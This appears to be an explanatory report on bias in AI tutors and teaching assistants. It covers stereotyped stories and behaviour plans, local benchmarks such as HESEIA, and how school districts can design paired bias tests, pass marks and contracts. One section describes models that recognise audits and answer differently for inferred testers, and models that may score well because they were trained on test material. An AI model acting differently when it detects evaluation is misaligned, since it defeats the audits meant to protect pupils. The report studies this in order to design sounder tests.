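Applying this to an AI tutor requires inference, because no published experiment seems to have given a tutoring model false expectations about real pupils and measured what they learned. A tutor that starts every session with only a name and a label resembles a teacher who has just met the class, which is when expectations had the most influence. But a pupil may care less about a program's assessment of her than about her teacher's.

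A low expectation can also harm a pupil who doesn't sense it, through the material she is given rather than her view of herself. Torney gives the example of a new teacher who relies on a tool that simplifies texts for struggling readers. A pupil who reads only easier texts for a whole school year gets no practice with texts at her grade level.

### Teenagers in text that adults wrote

Adults write most of the text about teenagers that a model learns from. To find out what models pick up from it, Wolfe and colleagues wrote 15 neutral sentence openings, such as "At school, the teenager" and "With their friends, the teenager". Three base models continued each opening 15 times. Thirteen teenagers in the United States and 18 in Nepal completed the same openings.

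| Who completed the sentences | Share that described a social problem |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, English | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B, English | 29% |
| A small GPT-2 model, Nepali | 13% |
| US teenagers | under 4% |
| Nepalese teenagers | under 1% |

About half of the problems in the English models' sentences involved violence, and others involved drugs or mental illness. The models' sentences about parties were the most likely to describe a problem, and those about work the least. The teenagers wrote that someone at school "studies in class" or eats lunch.

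Since these were base models, the pattern must have come from pretraining, not from annotators or safety training. Many continuations were written like news reports, and one included a Getty Images photo credit. This suggests that journalism was an important source, though Wolfe and colleagues did not test this by training models with and without news. Quality filters that favour news over pupils' writing could make the problem worse.

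The teenagers' answers are not a neutral record of teenage life either, because they were writing for university researchers, with their parents' consent, and may have left out drinking or fights. The groups were also small. The paper reports no correlation between how well US participants thought 20 adjectives described teenagers and how closely English word embeddings linked those adjectives with teenagers. But with only 20 words, a correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

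GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023. Wolfe told the University of Washington (2025) that some of the explicit toxicity has been fixed in newer models, but that the earlier associations could persist and affect answers in less obvious ways. A tutoring model might, for example, read trouble into an ordinary story about a party, though the study did not test this.

One remedy is to train models on text written for children and sometimes by them, as Mir Tafseer Nayeem and Davood Rafiei did with KidLM (2024). They reported that the model understood texts for lower grades better and avoided some stereotypes. But text for children mostly reflects what adults want them to read. Collecting more of children's own writing raises the privacy problem that led Gururangan and colleagues not to train a model on school newspapers.

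The teenagers in the workshops were optimistic that AI could correct media stereotypes if it learned from people their age. They disagreed about what a fair portrayal would be. The Americans wanted models to show how varied teenagers are, while the Nepalese wanted models to show teenagers' good qualities.

### Who struggles and who helps in models' stories

Teachers and pupils also use models to write stories and examples, which can contain stereotypes about learners even if the model has no information about the reader. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts in 2023 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and PaLM 2.

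For each of 15 school subjects, every model wrote 1,000 stories about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". The prompts gave no names or ethnic groups. The table shows how often some of the most common names with a strong ethnic association appeared in each role.

| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
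| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | 52 | 21 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria was the struggling student in 18% of the 75,000 stories. In one story by Claude 2, she has just moved from Mexico and struggles in Spanish class, although Spanish is her first language. John tutors her, and she gains confidence "thanks to John's patient teaching". Priya and Amari were exceptions to the pattern only because PaLM 2 wrote them as star students.

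Some summaries of the study mention differences of a thousandfold or more, which come from names that hardly ever appeared as the star. In the 2025 conference version by Shieh and colleagues, Claude cast Juan as the struggling student 1,380 times and as the star once. Two more stories with Juan as the star would have cut that ratio to 460. The raw counts are more informative. They show that Sarah struggled more often than Juan did, and that the main difference between them is that she was also often the star.

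The prompt called only the star student "American", which may explain part of the result. This wording could lead a model to make the other student a foreigner, as happened with Maria from Mexico and, in another story, Ahmed from Cairo. But when the prompt asked for a single American student who excels in a subject, Sarah appeared 11,699 times, Maria 550 times and Juan eight times. The word "American" apparently led the models to choose English names.

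Indigenous pupils were nearly absent. In Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?*, Vassel says that when Native Americans did appear, other students were usually studying their history or traditions. Stories about a successful Native American student used phrases such as "against all odds", which imply that success is unusual for the group.

No children read these stories in the study. Shieh and colleagues infer harm partly from stereotype threat, the theory that reminding people of a stereotype about their group makes them perform worse. The evidence for it in schools is disputed. In 2018 Paulette Flore, Joris Mulder and Jelte Wicherts published a preregistered experiment on 2,064 Dutch high-school pupils, in which reminders of the stereotype about girls and mathematics did not lower girls' scores. A simpler worry is that a pupil called Maria and her classmates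 will read hundreds of examples in which someone named Maria needs help.

Newer models still write stereotyped stories. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages, each with one specified fact about the main character. In all 23 models, characters with low incomes were disproportionately likely to have only a basic education. In 14, the same was true of characters from South or Central America. The study covered characters of all ages and did not repeat the scenes with a star student and a struggling one, so it doesn't show whether newer models portray Maria any better in them.

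All the models also produced associations that they rated as harmful when asked directly. A school therefore can't rely on asking a model whether its stories are fair. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that pretraining is the root cause because many of the stereotypes appear in most models. That is plausible, but developers also use similar data in later training.

### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

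A stereotype has more direct consequences when it affects a school's decision about a pupil. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four AI assistants for teachers: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated such tools "Moderate Risk" overall and advised schools not to use them for behaviour plans.

Two of the products, Gemini and MagicSchool, had a feature that suggested ways to deal with a pupil's behaviour. The testers wrote a description of a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and submitted it 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, half of them boys' names and half girls'.

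Chalkbeat gives examples of plans from Gemini. Annie's plan recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's recommended "immediate" responses and positive reinforcement of "desired behaviors". Kareem's advised the teacher to define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, but didn't mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

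Google and MagicSchool both told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the results. Google still turned off the shortcut to this feature in Google Classroom while it did more testing. MagicSchool had advertised its assistant on its website as "an unbiased tool to aid in decision-making for restorative practices". The company said that it warns users on its platform about bias and tells them not to enter pupils' names, and that it was working with Common Sense Media to improve how it detects bias.

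The test is a sensible use of paired prompts, but the published accounts don't show how large the differences were. A few quotations aren't enough, because a model also varies its wording between two plans for the same name. Samples of 50 are also fairly small. If half the plans in one group mention positive reinforcement, the share in the other group would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The companies' failure to reproduce the result is equally hard to judge without details of their tests. Publishing all 100 plans, with a count of specific recommendations for each group of names, would let outsiders check both claims.

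In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) studied adultification, the tendency to treat Black girls as older and more responsible for their actions than white girls of the same age. They told models that two schoolgirls, such as Erin and Latasha, were "acting out", and asked the models to invent a profile for each girl and assign suspension or detention.

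Girls with Black-associated names got a suspension more often than girls with white-associated names. The gap in suspension rates was 16 percentage points for GPT-4o, 14 for Llama 3.1 70B and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-3.5 it was 4, which could be chance. If one girl in every pair got the suspension, a gap of 16 points means GPT-4o chose the girl with the Black-associated name 58% of the time. None of the models showed a significant gap against girls with Asian-associated names.

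When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o directly about traits such as how defiant or dangerous girls of each race are, it rated Black girls more favourably than white girls. Asking directly about race would have missed the bias, as in the work on dialect by Hofmann and colleagues.

The models made up the girls' behaviour as well as their punishments. In the published example from Llama 3.1 70B, Erin talks back to teachers, whereas Latasha gets into a fight and damages property, so a suspension for Latasha follows from the behaviour the model invented. Because the stereotype had already shaped that behaviour, the gap might be smaller when a teacher describes what a real pupil did, but it could return if the tool fills in details the teacher left out. Black pupils in the US are already suspended at higher rates than white pupils, but neither test examined whether a model led to a harsher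 punishment for a real pupil.

As a simple precaution, a teacher using this feature can leave the pupil's name out of the prompt, since it adds nothing to a plan about reading and aggression. Prothero reports that Common Sense Media also advises teachers to consider whether personal details will improve an answer or bias it.

### Stereotypes that teachers and pupils in Argentina knew

Most tests for stereotypes come from the United States or are translations of American ones. *HESEIA* (Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spanish test that 370 high-school teachers and 5,370 pupils aged 13 to 19 helped to write, mostly in and around Córdoba, Argentina. The teachers took a course on AI and bias, and 245 finished it and ran lessons on stereotypes with their own classes.

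Teachers learned to write sentences that differ in one detail about a social group, such as "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and "A teacher from Buenos Aires is poor". That pair refers to a local dispute over teachers' pay. Pupils wrote sentences related to their school subjects. A music class contributed the stereotype that the Cuarteto Cordobés, a local style of music, is for uneducated people, and a physics class wrote that wind power is for the rich. The collection contains 45,416 sentences.

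Ivetta and colleagues asked four models whether each sentence expressed a stereotype. They did the same with the Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs, a widely used American test. The table shows the percentage of sentences each model failed to recognise as stereotypes.

| Model | HESEIA | CrowS-Pairs in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 45 |
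| Mistral 7B | 35 | 16 |

Even when the models recognised a stereotype, they were less likely to reject it if it came from HESEIA. Gemini agreed with or was unsure about 44% of these sentences, compared with 19% of those from the translated test. A developer who used only the translated test would therefore have overestimated how well these models handle stereotypes that pupils in Córdoba meet.

The imported categories were also too narrow. Teachers and pupils put 27% of their labels in mathematics and 36% in sociology under "Other", because standard headings such as gender or nationality did not fit. For almost every kind of bias, more than half of the sentences also involved another kind, as in a sentence about someone who is both poor and Venezuelan.

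Part of the gap between the tests may be due to unclear sentences. HESEIA's examples include "If you are rich and from Brazil you should be a lawyer", which many people might not recognise as a stereotype either. Ivetta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody from outside these communities checked the sentences. The teachers also volunteered for the course, so they may have been unusually interested in bias. Asking outside readers to rate the same sentences would show how much of the gap comes from local knowledge.

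The project also changed the teachers' views. Before the course, most chose the neutral answer to statements such as "AI systems have no opinions and cannot discriminate". Afterwards, more than 60% disagreed with each of the five statements. If many teachers start out unsure whether AI can discriminate, pupils can't rely on them to notice when it does.

### Testing without putting children at risk

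Researchers can directly measure whether a biased tutor harms children only by letting it teach some of them. This becomes harder to justify as they have more reason to suspect harm, and it would be wrong to randomly assign children to receive demeaning feedback.

Testers can avoid putting children at risk by having adults pose as pupils or a model simulate a student. These tests can find harsher plans or vaguer comments, but they can't show whether a 13-year-old believes a comment or gives up after reading it. An adult tester may also write more clearly than a child and spot a wrong answer that a child would accept. Harvey and colleagues interviewed providers of educational technology, who concentrated on harms they could measure from a model's outputs and had no way to measure most of the broader effects that worried educators.

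Leaving children out of testing doesn't protect them if schools use the tool anyway. When a company turns a product on by default, every pupil who uses it takes part in a trial that has no comparison group and for which nobody has asked for consent.

Some ways of involving young people carry less risk. In HESEIA, pupils wrote the test sentences and did not depend on the models for marks or teaching. Teachers helped rewrite the consent form in age-appropriate language, could check and delete what their classes entered, and could use paper instead of software. The researchers had no direct contact with the pupils. They also kept openly offensive material out of the lessons, which they acknowledge may have limited what they learned about more severe harms, such as those involving violence. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes another approach, in which students looked for faults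 in an image generator and Google's search tools.

With consent, researchers can also run pupils' old essays or messages through a new tutor and have teachers read the replies, so no child sees them. This can't measure how pupils would react.

A trial can measure reactions by comparing a tool that pupils already use with a version meant to be fairer, such as one that never receives their names. This exposes no pupil to more bias than she would otherwise meet. Rosenthal and Jacobson similarly told teachers only that certain pupils would do well, never that others would do badly. Researchers can stop the trial early if one version clearly does better. This design suits only tools already in classrooms, so a new tool would first have to pass tests that involve no children.

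## Testing a tool before a school buys it

Before buying a product, most US school districts check whether it protects pupils' data. Shauna Knox, who once worked at the US Department of Education and now runs a product development company, proposes adding a test for bias to this check (*Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, 2026). Under her proposal, a district could not sign a contract for an AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children until the tool had passed.

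An evaluator compares the tool's responses to pairs of inputs that differ only in the writer's name and signs of the writer's background and way of speaking. The evaluator also checks what the tool teaches about people, such as whether it repeats stereotypes or leaves out parts of a group's history. A tool that fails either check is ineligible.

Knox proposes designing the test around the pupils whom digital tools have harmed before. She argues that a tool that is safe for them is safe for every child, but the audits of tutors don't support this. Income had the most widespread effect in one audit and first language the largest in another, so a tutor that treats one group fairly may still treat another badly. Knox also sets no limit on how much two responses may differ. Every tool would fail without one, because a model's wording varies from run to run.

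It is also unclear who should run the test. The vendor has full access to the tool but wants to sell it. Districts have more reason to be strict, but Knox acknowledges in The Hechinger Report that almost none has the staff, training or technology to do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* recommends state programmes that give districts technical help and hold vendors accountable. This seems the most workable option, because a state office could write one test for many products and each district could add essays by its own pupils.

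### What the tutor will do, and for whom

Suppose the district that includes Northgate and Southgate is thinking of buying the grade 8 writing tutor. It first lists everything the tutor will do, such as commenting on drafts, suggesting marks, choosing exercises and answering questions. Districts don't always know this even about tools they own. According to LAist's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals*, school board members in San Diego didn't know their district had bought a program that suggests grades for writing. A teacher who liked the program said it sometimes gave the wrong grade.

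USC Rossier (2026), the education school of the University of Southern California, bases its advice to districts on where the stakes are highest. For this tutor, the stakes are highest for the suggested marks, if they help decide who enters the advanced English class.

The district then lists the groups in its schools and the ways the tutor could learn who a pupil is. It settles on eight cues:

- Three explicit cues come from the pupil's profile: English learner, learning disability and low family income.
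- Five implicit cues come from the pupil's own writing: a mention of Southgate, a name common among Black Americans, African American Language, phrasing typical of a second-language writer, and the remark "I'm bad at writing".

The district also asks the vendor for documents. These should name the base model and its version, describe who wrote and marked the essays used for fine-tuning, and include the standing instructions and every item of pupil data that the software puts in a prompt. They should also report any bias tests the vendor has run, with the number of essays and the size of each gap. If the software never sends family income to the model, the district can drop that cue. If the fine-tuning included no essays in African American Language, that dialect needs more attention because biases from pretraining are most likely to remain there.

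### Paired tests and blind readers

The testers take essays by grade 8 pupils, with permission and without names, and submit each one with no cue and then with each cue. They also submit every essay a second time with no cue, to measure how much the tutor's responses vary by chance. Native speakers should write or check the dialect versions. The district records the suggested mark, whether the tutor criticises the argument, how much it praises, how hard the next exercise is, and whether its answers to questions are correct.

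Before testing the tool, teachers have to decide which differences are acceptable, such as extra vocabulary help for an English learner. If the marking guide gives points for standard spelling, an answer written in dialect may lose those points but should not lose any for its reasoning.

Ideally, testers also run the same essays through the base model, but most vendors cannot provide access to it because they rent a finished model from another company. In that case, testers can run the essays through the rented model without the vendor's instructions and compare the results with the tutor's. This shows what the instructions add or remove, but not what pretraining contributed.

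Counts don't measure whether a comment is useful, so teachers also read a sample. Someone must first remove phrases that give the cue away. The teachers then see two comments on the same essay, without knowing which cue produced which, and choose the one that would help the pupil more. If the cue made no difference, they would choose each version about half the time. With 50 pairs, they would have to choose one version at least 33 times for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

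In the second part of Knox's test, the testers ask the tool for stories and explanations of history without describing the pupil, then count who appears in which role. A struggling Maria in 50 of 100 stories would be evidence of a stereotype, but one such story is not.

### How many essays the test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap the district wants to find. If g is that gap and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, the number of pairs is roughly

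n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / g)² = 7.85 × (s / g)²

A measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is 2.8 standard errors from zero, the test will detect it 80% of the time.

In the invented figures used earlier for the tutor, marks have a standard deviation of 10 points between pupils and 5 points within pairs. The last column shows how many essays the district would need if it compared two separate groups of essays instead.

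| Gap in marks | Effect size | Pairs needed | Unpaired essays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.2 | 50 | 800 |
| 1 point | 0.1 | 200 | 3,100 |
| 0.5 points | 0.05 | 800 | 12,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pairs. Yes-or-no measures need more pairs than marks do. If the tutor criticises the argument in one version but not the other in 30% of pairs, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between the versions takes about 940 pairs.

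Running each version several times also helps, but less than adding essays. Suppose marks for the same text vary with a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run. This randomness accounts for 18 of the 25 units of variance within pairs. Averaging four runs cuts the 18 to 4.5, so detecting a 1-point gap takes about 90 pairs instead of 200, but the testers must collect 720 responses instead of 400. Repeated runs make sense for the dialect versions, which take people time to write. Adding essays is better when a program can insert the cues.

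Eight cues and five measures make 40 comparisons. At the 5% threshold, even a fair tutor would produce two false alarms on average, and if the comparisons were independent, it would have an 87% chance of producing at least one. Dividing the threshold by 40 brings that chance below 5%, but doubles the number of pairs needed to detect a 1-point gap, to about 410. Repeating only the suspicious comparisons on new essays takes less testing, and a false alarm has a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction.

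### Setting the pass marks in advance

A tutor passes an ordinary significance test if the data don't show clear evidence of a gap, which rewards a vendor for testing too little. With 10 pairs, almost any tutor would pass. In an equivalence test, the district chooses the largest gap it will accept, and the tutor passes only if the data rule out anything larger.

The choice should depend on how a gap would affect pupils. Suppose that marks follow a bell curve and the top 30% of pupils enter the advanced class. Suppose also that Southgate pupils would normally do as well as pupils overall, but the tutor takes one point off each of their marks. Only 26.6% of them would then get in, instead of 30%. The effect size is just 0.1, but the group would lose about one in nine of its places.

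Say the district accepts no more than 1 point and runs 400 pairs for each cue. The standard error is then 0.25, and the 90% interval that this kind of test normally uses extends 0.41 points either side of the measured gap. The results might be:

| Cue | Measured gap | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | −0.2 | −0.61 to 0.21 | Pass |
| Southgate | −0.5 | −0.91 to −0.09 | Pass, with a small but probably real gap |
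| Low income | −0.8 | −1.21 to −0.39 | Undecided, needs more pairs |
| African American Language | −1.9 | −2.31 to −1.49 | Fail |

With 40 pairs, the interval would extend 1.3 points either side, so no result could pass.

Testing many groups makes it more likely that a vendor's fair tutor will fail by chance. If the tutor had to pass all 40 comparisons and each were as noisy as this one, a completely fair tutor would fail at least one about half the time with 400 pairs, but less than 1% of the time with 800. The district should therefore plan for about 800 essays, or decide beforehand which few comparisons will determine whether the tutor passes.

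The pass marks also need to include a minimum level of quality, because a tutor can treat all pupils equally badly. The district should set all these numbers before anyone runs the tutor. Otherwise, the district will be tempted to accept whatever gap it finds.

### A small supervised trial

Simulations and old essays can't show how pupils will use the tutor. Sumner County Schools in Tennessee began with a five-day "micro-pilot" of Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing, according to News From The States. A five-day trial in a few classrooms can reveal confusing instructions or wrong answers, but it includes far too few pupils to measure a gap between groups.

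In the imaginary district, teachers would see each reply before the pupil did, and no suggested mark would count. The district could then use the pupils' messages in further paired tests. If the trial grows, the district can use differential item functioning, a method from exam design that compares people of equal ability from different groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Education & Workforce* describes it as a common way to look for bias in test questions. Here, the district would compare the tutor's marks for pupils from different groups whose essays had received the same blind mark from a teacher.

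### UPchieve's check before a launch

UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* describes a check from 2024. UPchieve, a US non-profit whose volunteers tutor low-income students online, wanted a model to estimate how good each student was at mathematics from transcripts of tutoring sessions. UPchieve already had some students' scores on a standardised test, on a scale from 0 to 1400. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus estimated these scores from 66 sessions, and UPchieve compared the models' errors across racial groups.

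Neither model showed a statistically significant difference between groups, but the check had little chance of finding one. The published statistics imply that the comparison used only 45 or 46 sessions, split into five groups. Two groups of nine sessions would have to differ by well over one standard deviation for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gap between real and estimated scores looked largest for Asian students in both models, and UPchieve calls it large but not significant.

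UPchieve had also planned a paired test, in which models would translate the transcripts into African American Language and a Mexican American mix of Spanish and English. It dropped the test because the models produced ordinary Spanish or an outdated, stereotyped version of the dialect. Newer models may do better, but these failures are a good reason to use native speakers instead.

UPchieve learned more by reading the models' explanations. The models tended to treat students' statements that they were bad at mathematics as true, even when they weren't. This could penalise students who have learned to be modest, so the imaginary district includes "I'm bad at writing" among its cues. The models also gave the same session different scores on different runs, and they commented on "professionalism" and "engagement" although UPchieve had told them to judge only mathematics.

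UPchieve then launched the feature with safeguards, including using a marking guide, breaking the judgement into smaller questions and combining several scores. These are sensible, but UPchieve reports no test of whether they reduced the errors. Its 46 sessions are too few to support its statement that the models "do not bias scores", though elsewhere it calls the results indicative and suggests an equivalence test for future work.

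### How a test can mislead

A model may answer differently depending on who appears to be testing it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports a test of six models on 500 survey questions on which US Democrats and Republicans disagree. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to 14% to 43%. A matching progressive introduction raised it only to 85% to 93%.

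The models seem to have treated the asker as some kind of researcher even without an introduction. When the researchers asked them to describe the likely asker, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Introducing the asker as an AI audit researcher changed the results by no more than 5 points. This could be because the models already treated the asker as a researcher, or because an auditor's identity has little effect.

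The study covered political opinions, so it doesn't show that a tutor would mark essays differently for a tester. But models in the audit of hiring, lending and medical decisions also recognised undisguised tests nearly every time. A paired design doesn't remove the problem, because a model that recognises a test might treat both pupils more carefully than usual. The district should send essays through the normal pupil screen, in pupils' own words, mixed with ordinary work. It can also make some pairs obvious tests. If the gap between the two pupils shrinks in those pairs, the other results probably understate the bias too.

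A model may do well on a published bias test because its developers trained it on the test material. UPchieve suspected this when GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus described African Americans slightly more favourably than European Americans in response to a well-known set of prompts. A state office should therefore keep some of its test essays secret and replace them regularly.

### Retesting after the sale

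A vendor can switch to another model without telling its customers. Carnegie Learning's experiment with its mathematics tutor showed that a new model alone can change how a tutor responds to pupils. The contract should require notice before each change to the model or its instructions, time to repeat the test, and the right to cancel if the tutor fails.

The district can also watch for unannounced changes to the tool. If it resubmits the same 50 essays every week, the average mark should shift by less than 1.2 points in 95% of weeks, given the run-to-run variation assumed above. A larger shift, or a sudden change in the length or tone of the comments, would be a reason to repeat the full test. The weekly set should include some essays with cues, since an update could change marks for one group and leave the overall average almost unchanged.

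### What model developers test themselves

The tests a developer runs before releasing a model may not cover how a district will use it. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten reports in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic described their own pre-release tests. It found 23 evaluations of social bias, 14 of which used public benchmarks. Real uses in education were largely missing.

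By their count, 17 of the 23 evaluations assumed a user with bad intentions, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly harmful material. A teacher who asks for feedback on an essay does none of these things. The tests closest to education were still far from teaching. One benchmark question describes two pupils who stay behind after a mathematics class and asks which is bad at the subject. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model can answer correctly and still give girls easier exercises than boys. Anthropic ran a paired test of whether changing an applicant's race altered law school admission decisions, but that test did not cover tutoring.

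The reports in the review cover models that are now old. Before relying on a developer's assurance, a district should check the current system card (the report a company publishes with a new model) for tests of marking, feedback or tutoring. A general bias score does not replace these tests.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act treats some educational uses as high-risk, which brings duties such as examining training data for bias. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's list, which covers systems that decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. Emotion recognition in schools has been illegal since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes.

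The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would classify the imaginary tutor's marking and tutoring differently. A system is high-risk if its marks count towards a final grade. Giving tutoring feedback or adjusting the difficulty of material generally does not make it high-risk, but producing regular progress reports does if teachers use them to decide grades. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, a marking system would still be high-risk if a teacher approved each mark.

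This leaves a gap for the harms described earlier. A tutor could give some pupils easier exercises for a year without being classified as high-risk. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the Act, which includes evaluations whose results "are used to steer the learning process". According to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June.

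The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for education will not apply until 2 December 2027. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports in its latest update that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

US rules require less. Knox writes in The Hechinger Report that no state requires districts to test for bias and no law requires companies to disclose the bias they find. Oklahoma, which goes further than most states, requires an educator to review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom and does not allow AI to be the main basis for a grade or for holding a pupil back. Chalkbeat reports that AI guidelines the federal Department of Education issued in 2025 did not directly address bias.

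Knox also reports that the department has withdrawn a rule allowing it to act on statistical evidence that a tool harmed one group more than another. Its civil rights office now needs proof that a school or district intended to discriminate. A paired test can prove that a label changed the tutor's response, but it can't prove intent. This makes testing before purchase more important, because a family would find it harder to get a biased tool removed later.

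Some local rules are stricter. In June 2026 the trade publication MarketScale reported that New York City's schools would not use an AI tool until it had passed a review for bias and equity. By September the city had instead barred pupils up to grade 8 from using generative AI for a year, while it reviews all its classroom technology. Los Angeles restricted AI for pupils of all ages. Requiring a review achieves little if nobody has a method for it. USC Rossier also finds a gap between districts' written policies and what they do.

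Contracts may change practice sooner than laws. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Microsoft and Anthropic have accepted standards from the American Federation of Teachers, a union. The terms he describes cover privacy, data breaches and companion chatbots, but not bias tests. They let schools cancel a contract and seek damages, and a district could apply the same penalties if a tool fails a bias test.

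International guidance is not binding. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education suggests a minimum age of 13 for using such tools independently and recommends that schools check that they are ethically and educationally suitable. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children calls for fairness and non-discrimination. Neither sets a numerical standard that an AI tutor has to meet.

### Cost, delay and false assurance

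Vendors and districts will object to the cost, most of which is for people, not computing. Submitting each of 800 essays ten times, twice with no cue and once with each of the eight cues, produces 8,000 responses, which would cost $400 at an assumed five cents each. Rewriting the essays in African American Language and again in second-language phrasing would take 533 hours at 20 minutes per essay, or about $21,000 at $40 an hour. One small district could hardly afford that, but 50 districts sharing the essays would pay just over $400 each. Small vendors would also benefit, since they could pass one test instead of 50.

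Testing also delays a tool that might help pupils, some of whom will use an unchecked chatbot in the meantime. The district can reduce the delay by approving uses separately. It might allow comments on drafts after the first round of tests and hold back suggested marks until it finishes the undecided comparisons. Knox makes a similar point about bans, which remove useful tools along with harmful ones and don't help a district tell them apart.

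False assurance is harder to prevent. A tutor can pass a test with eight cues and still work badly for pupils whose dialect the test left out, and staff may stop looking for problems once they see a certificate. A specialist told The Hechinger Report that an unrepresentative test makes it "very easy to trick yourself" into thinking a system works. The district should therefore never certify a tutor as unbiased. It can publish which version it tested, for which uses and with which cues, and how large the remaining gaps might be. It can also let its approval lapse when the vendor changes the model.
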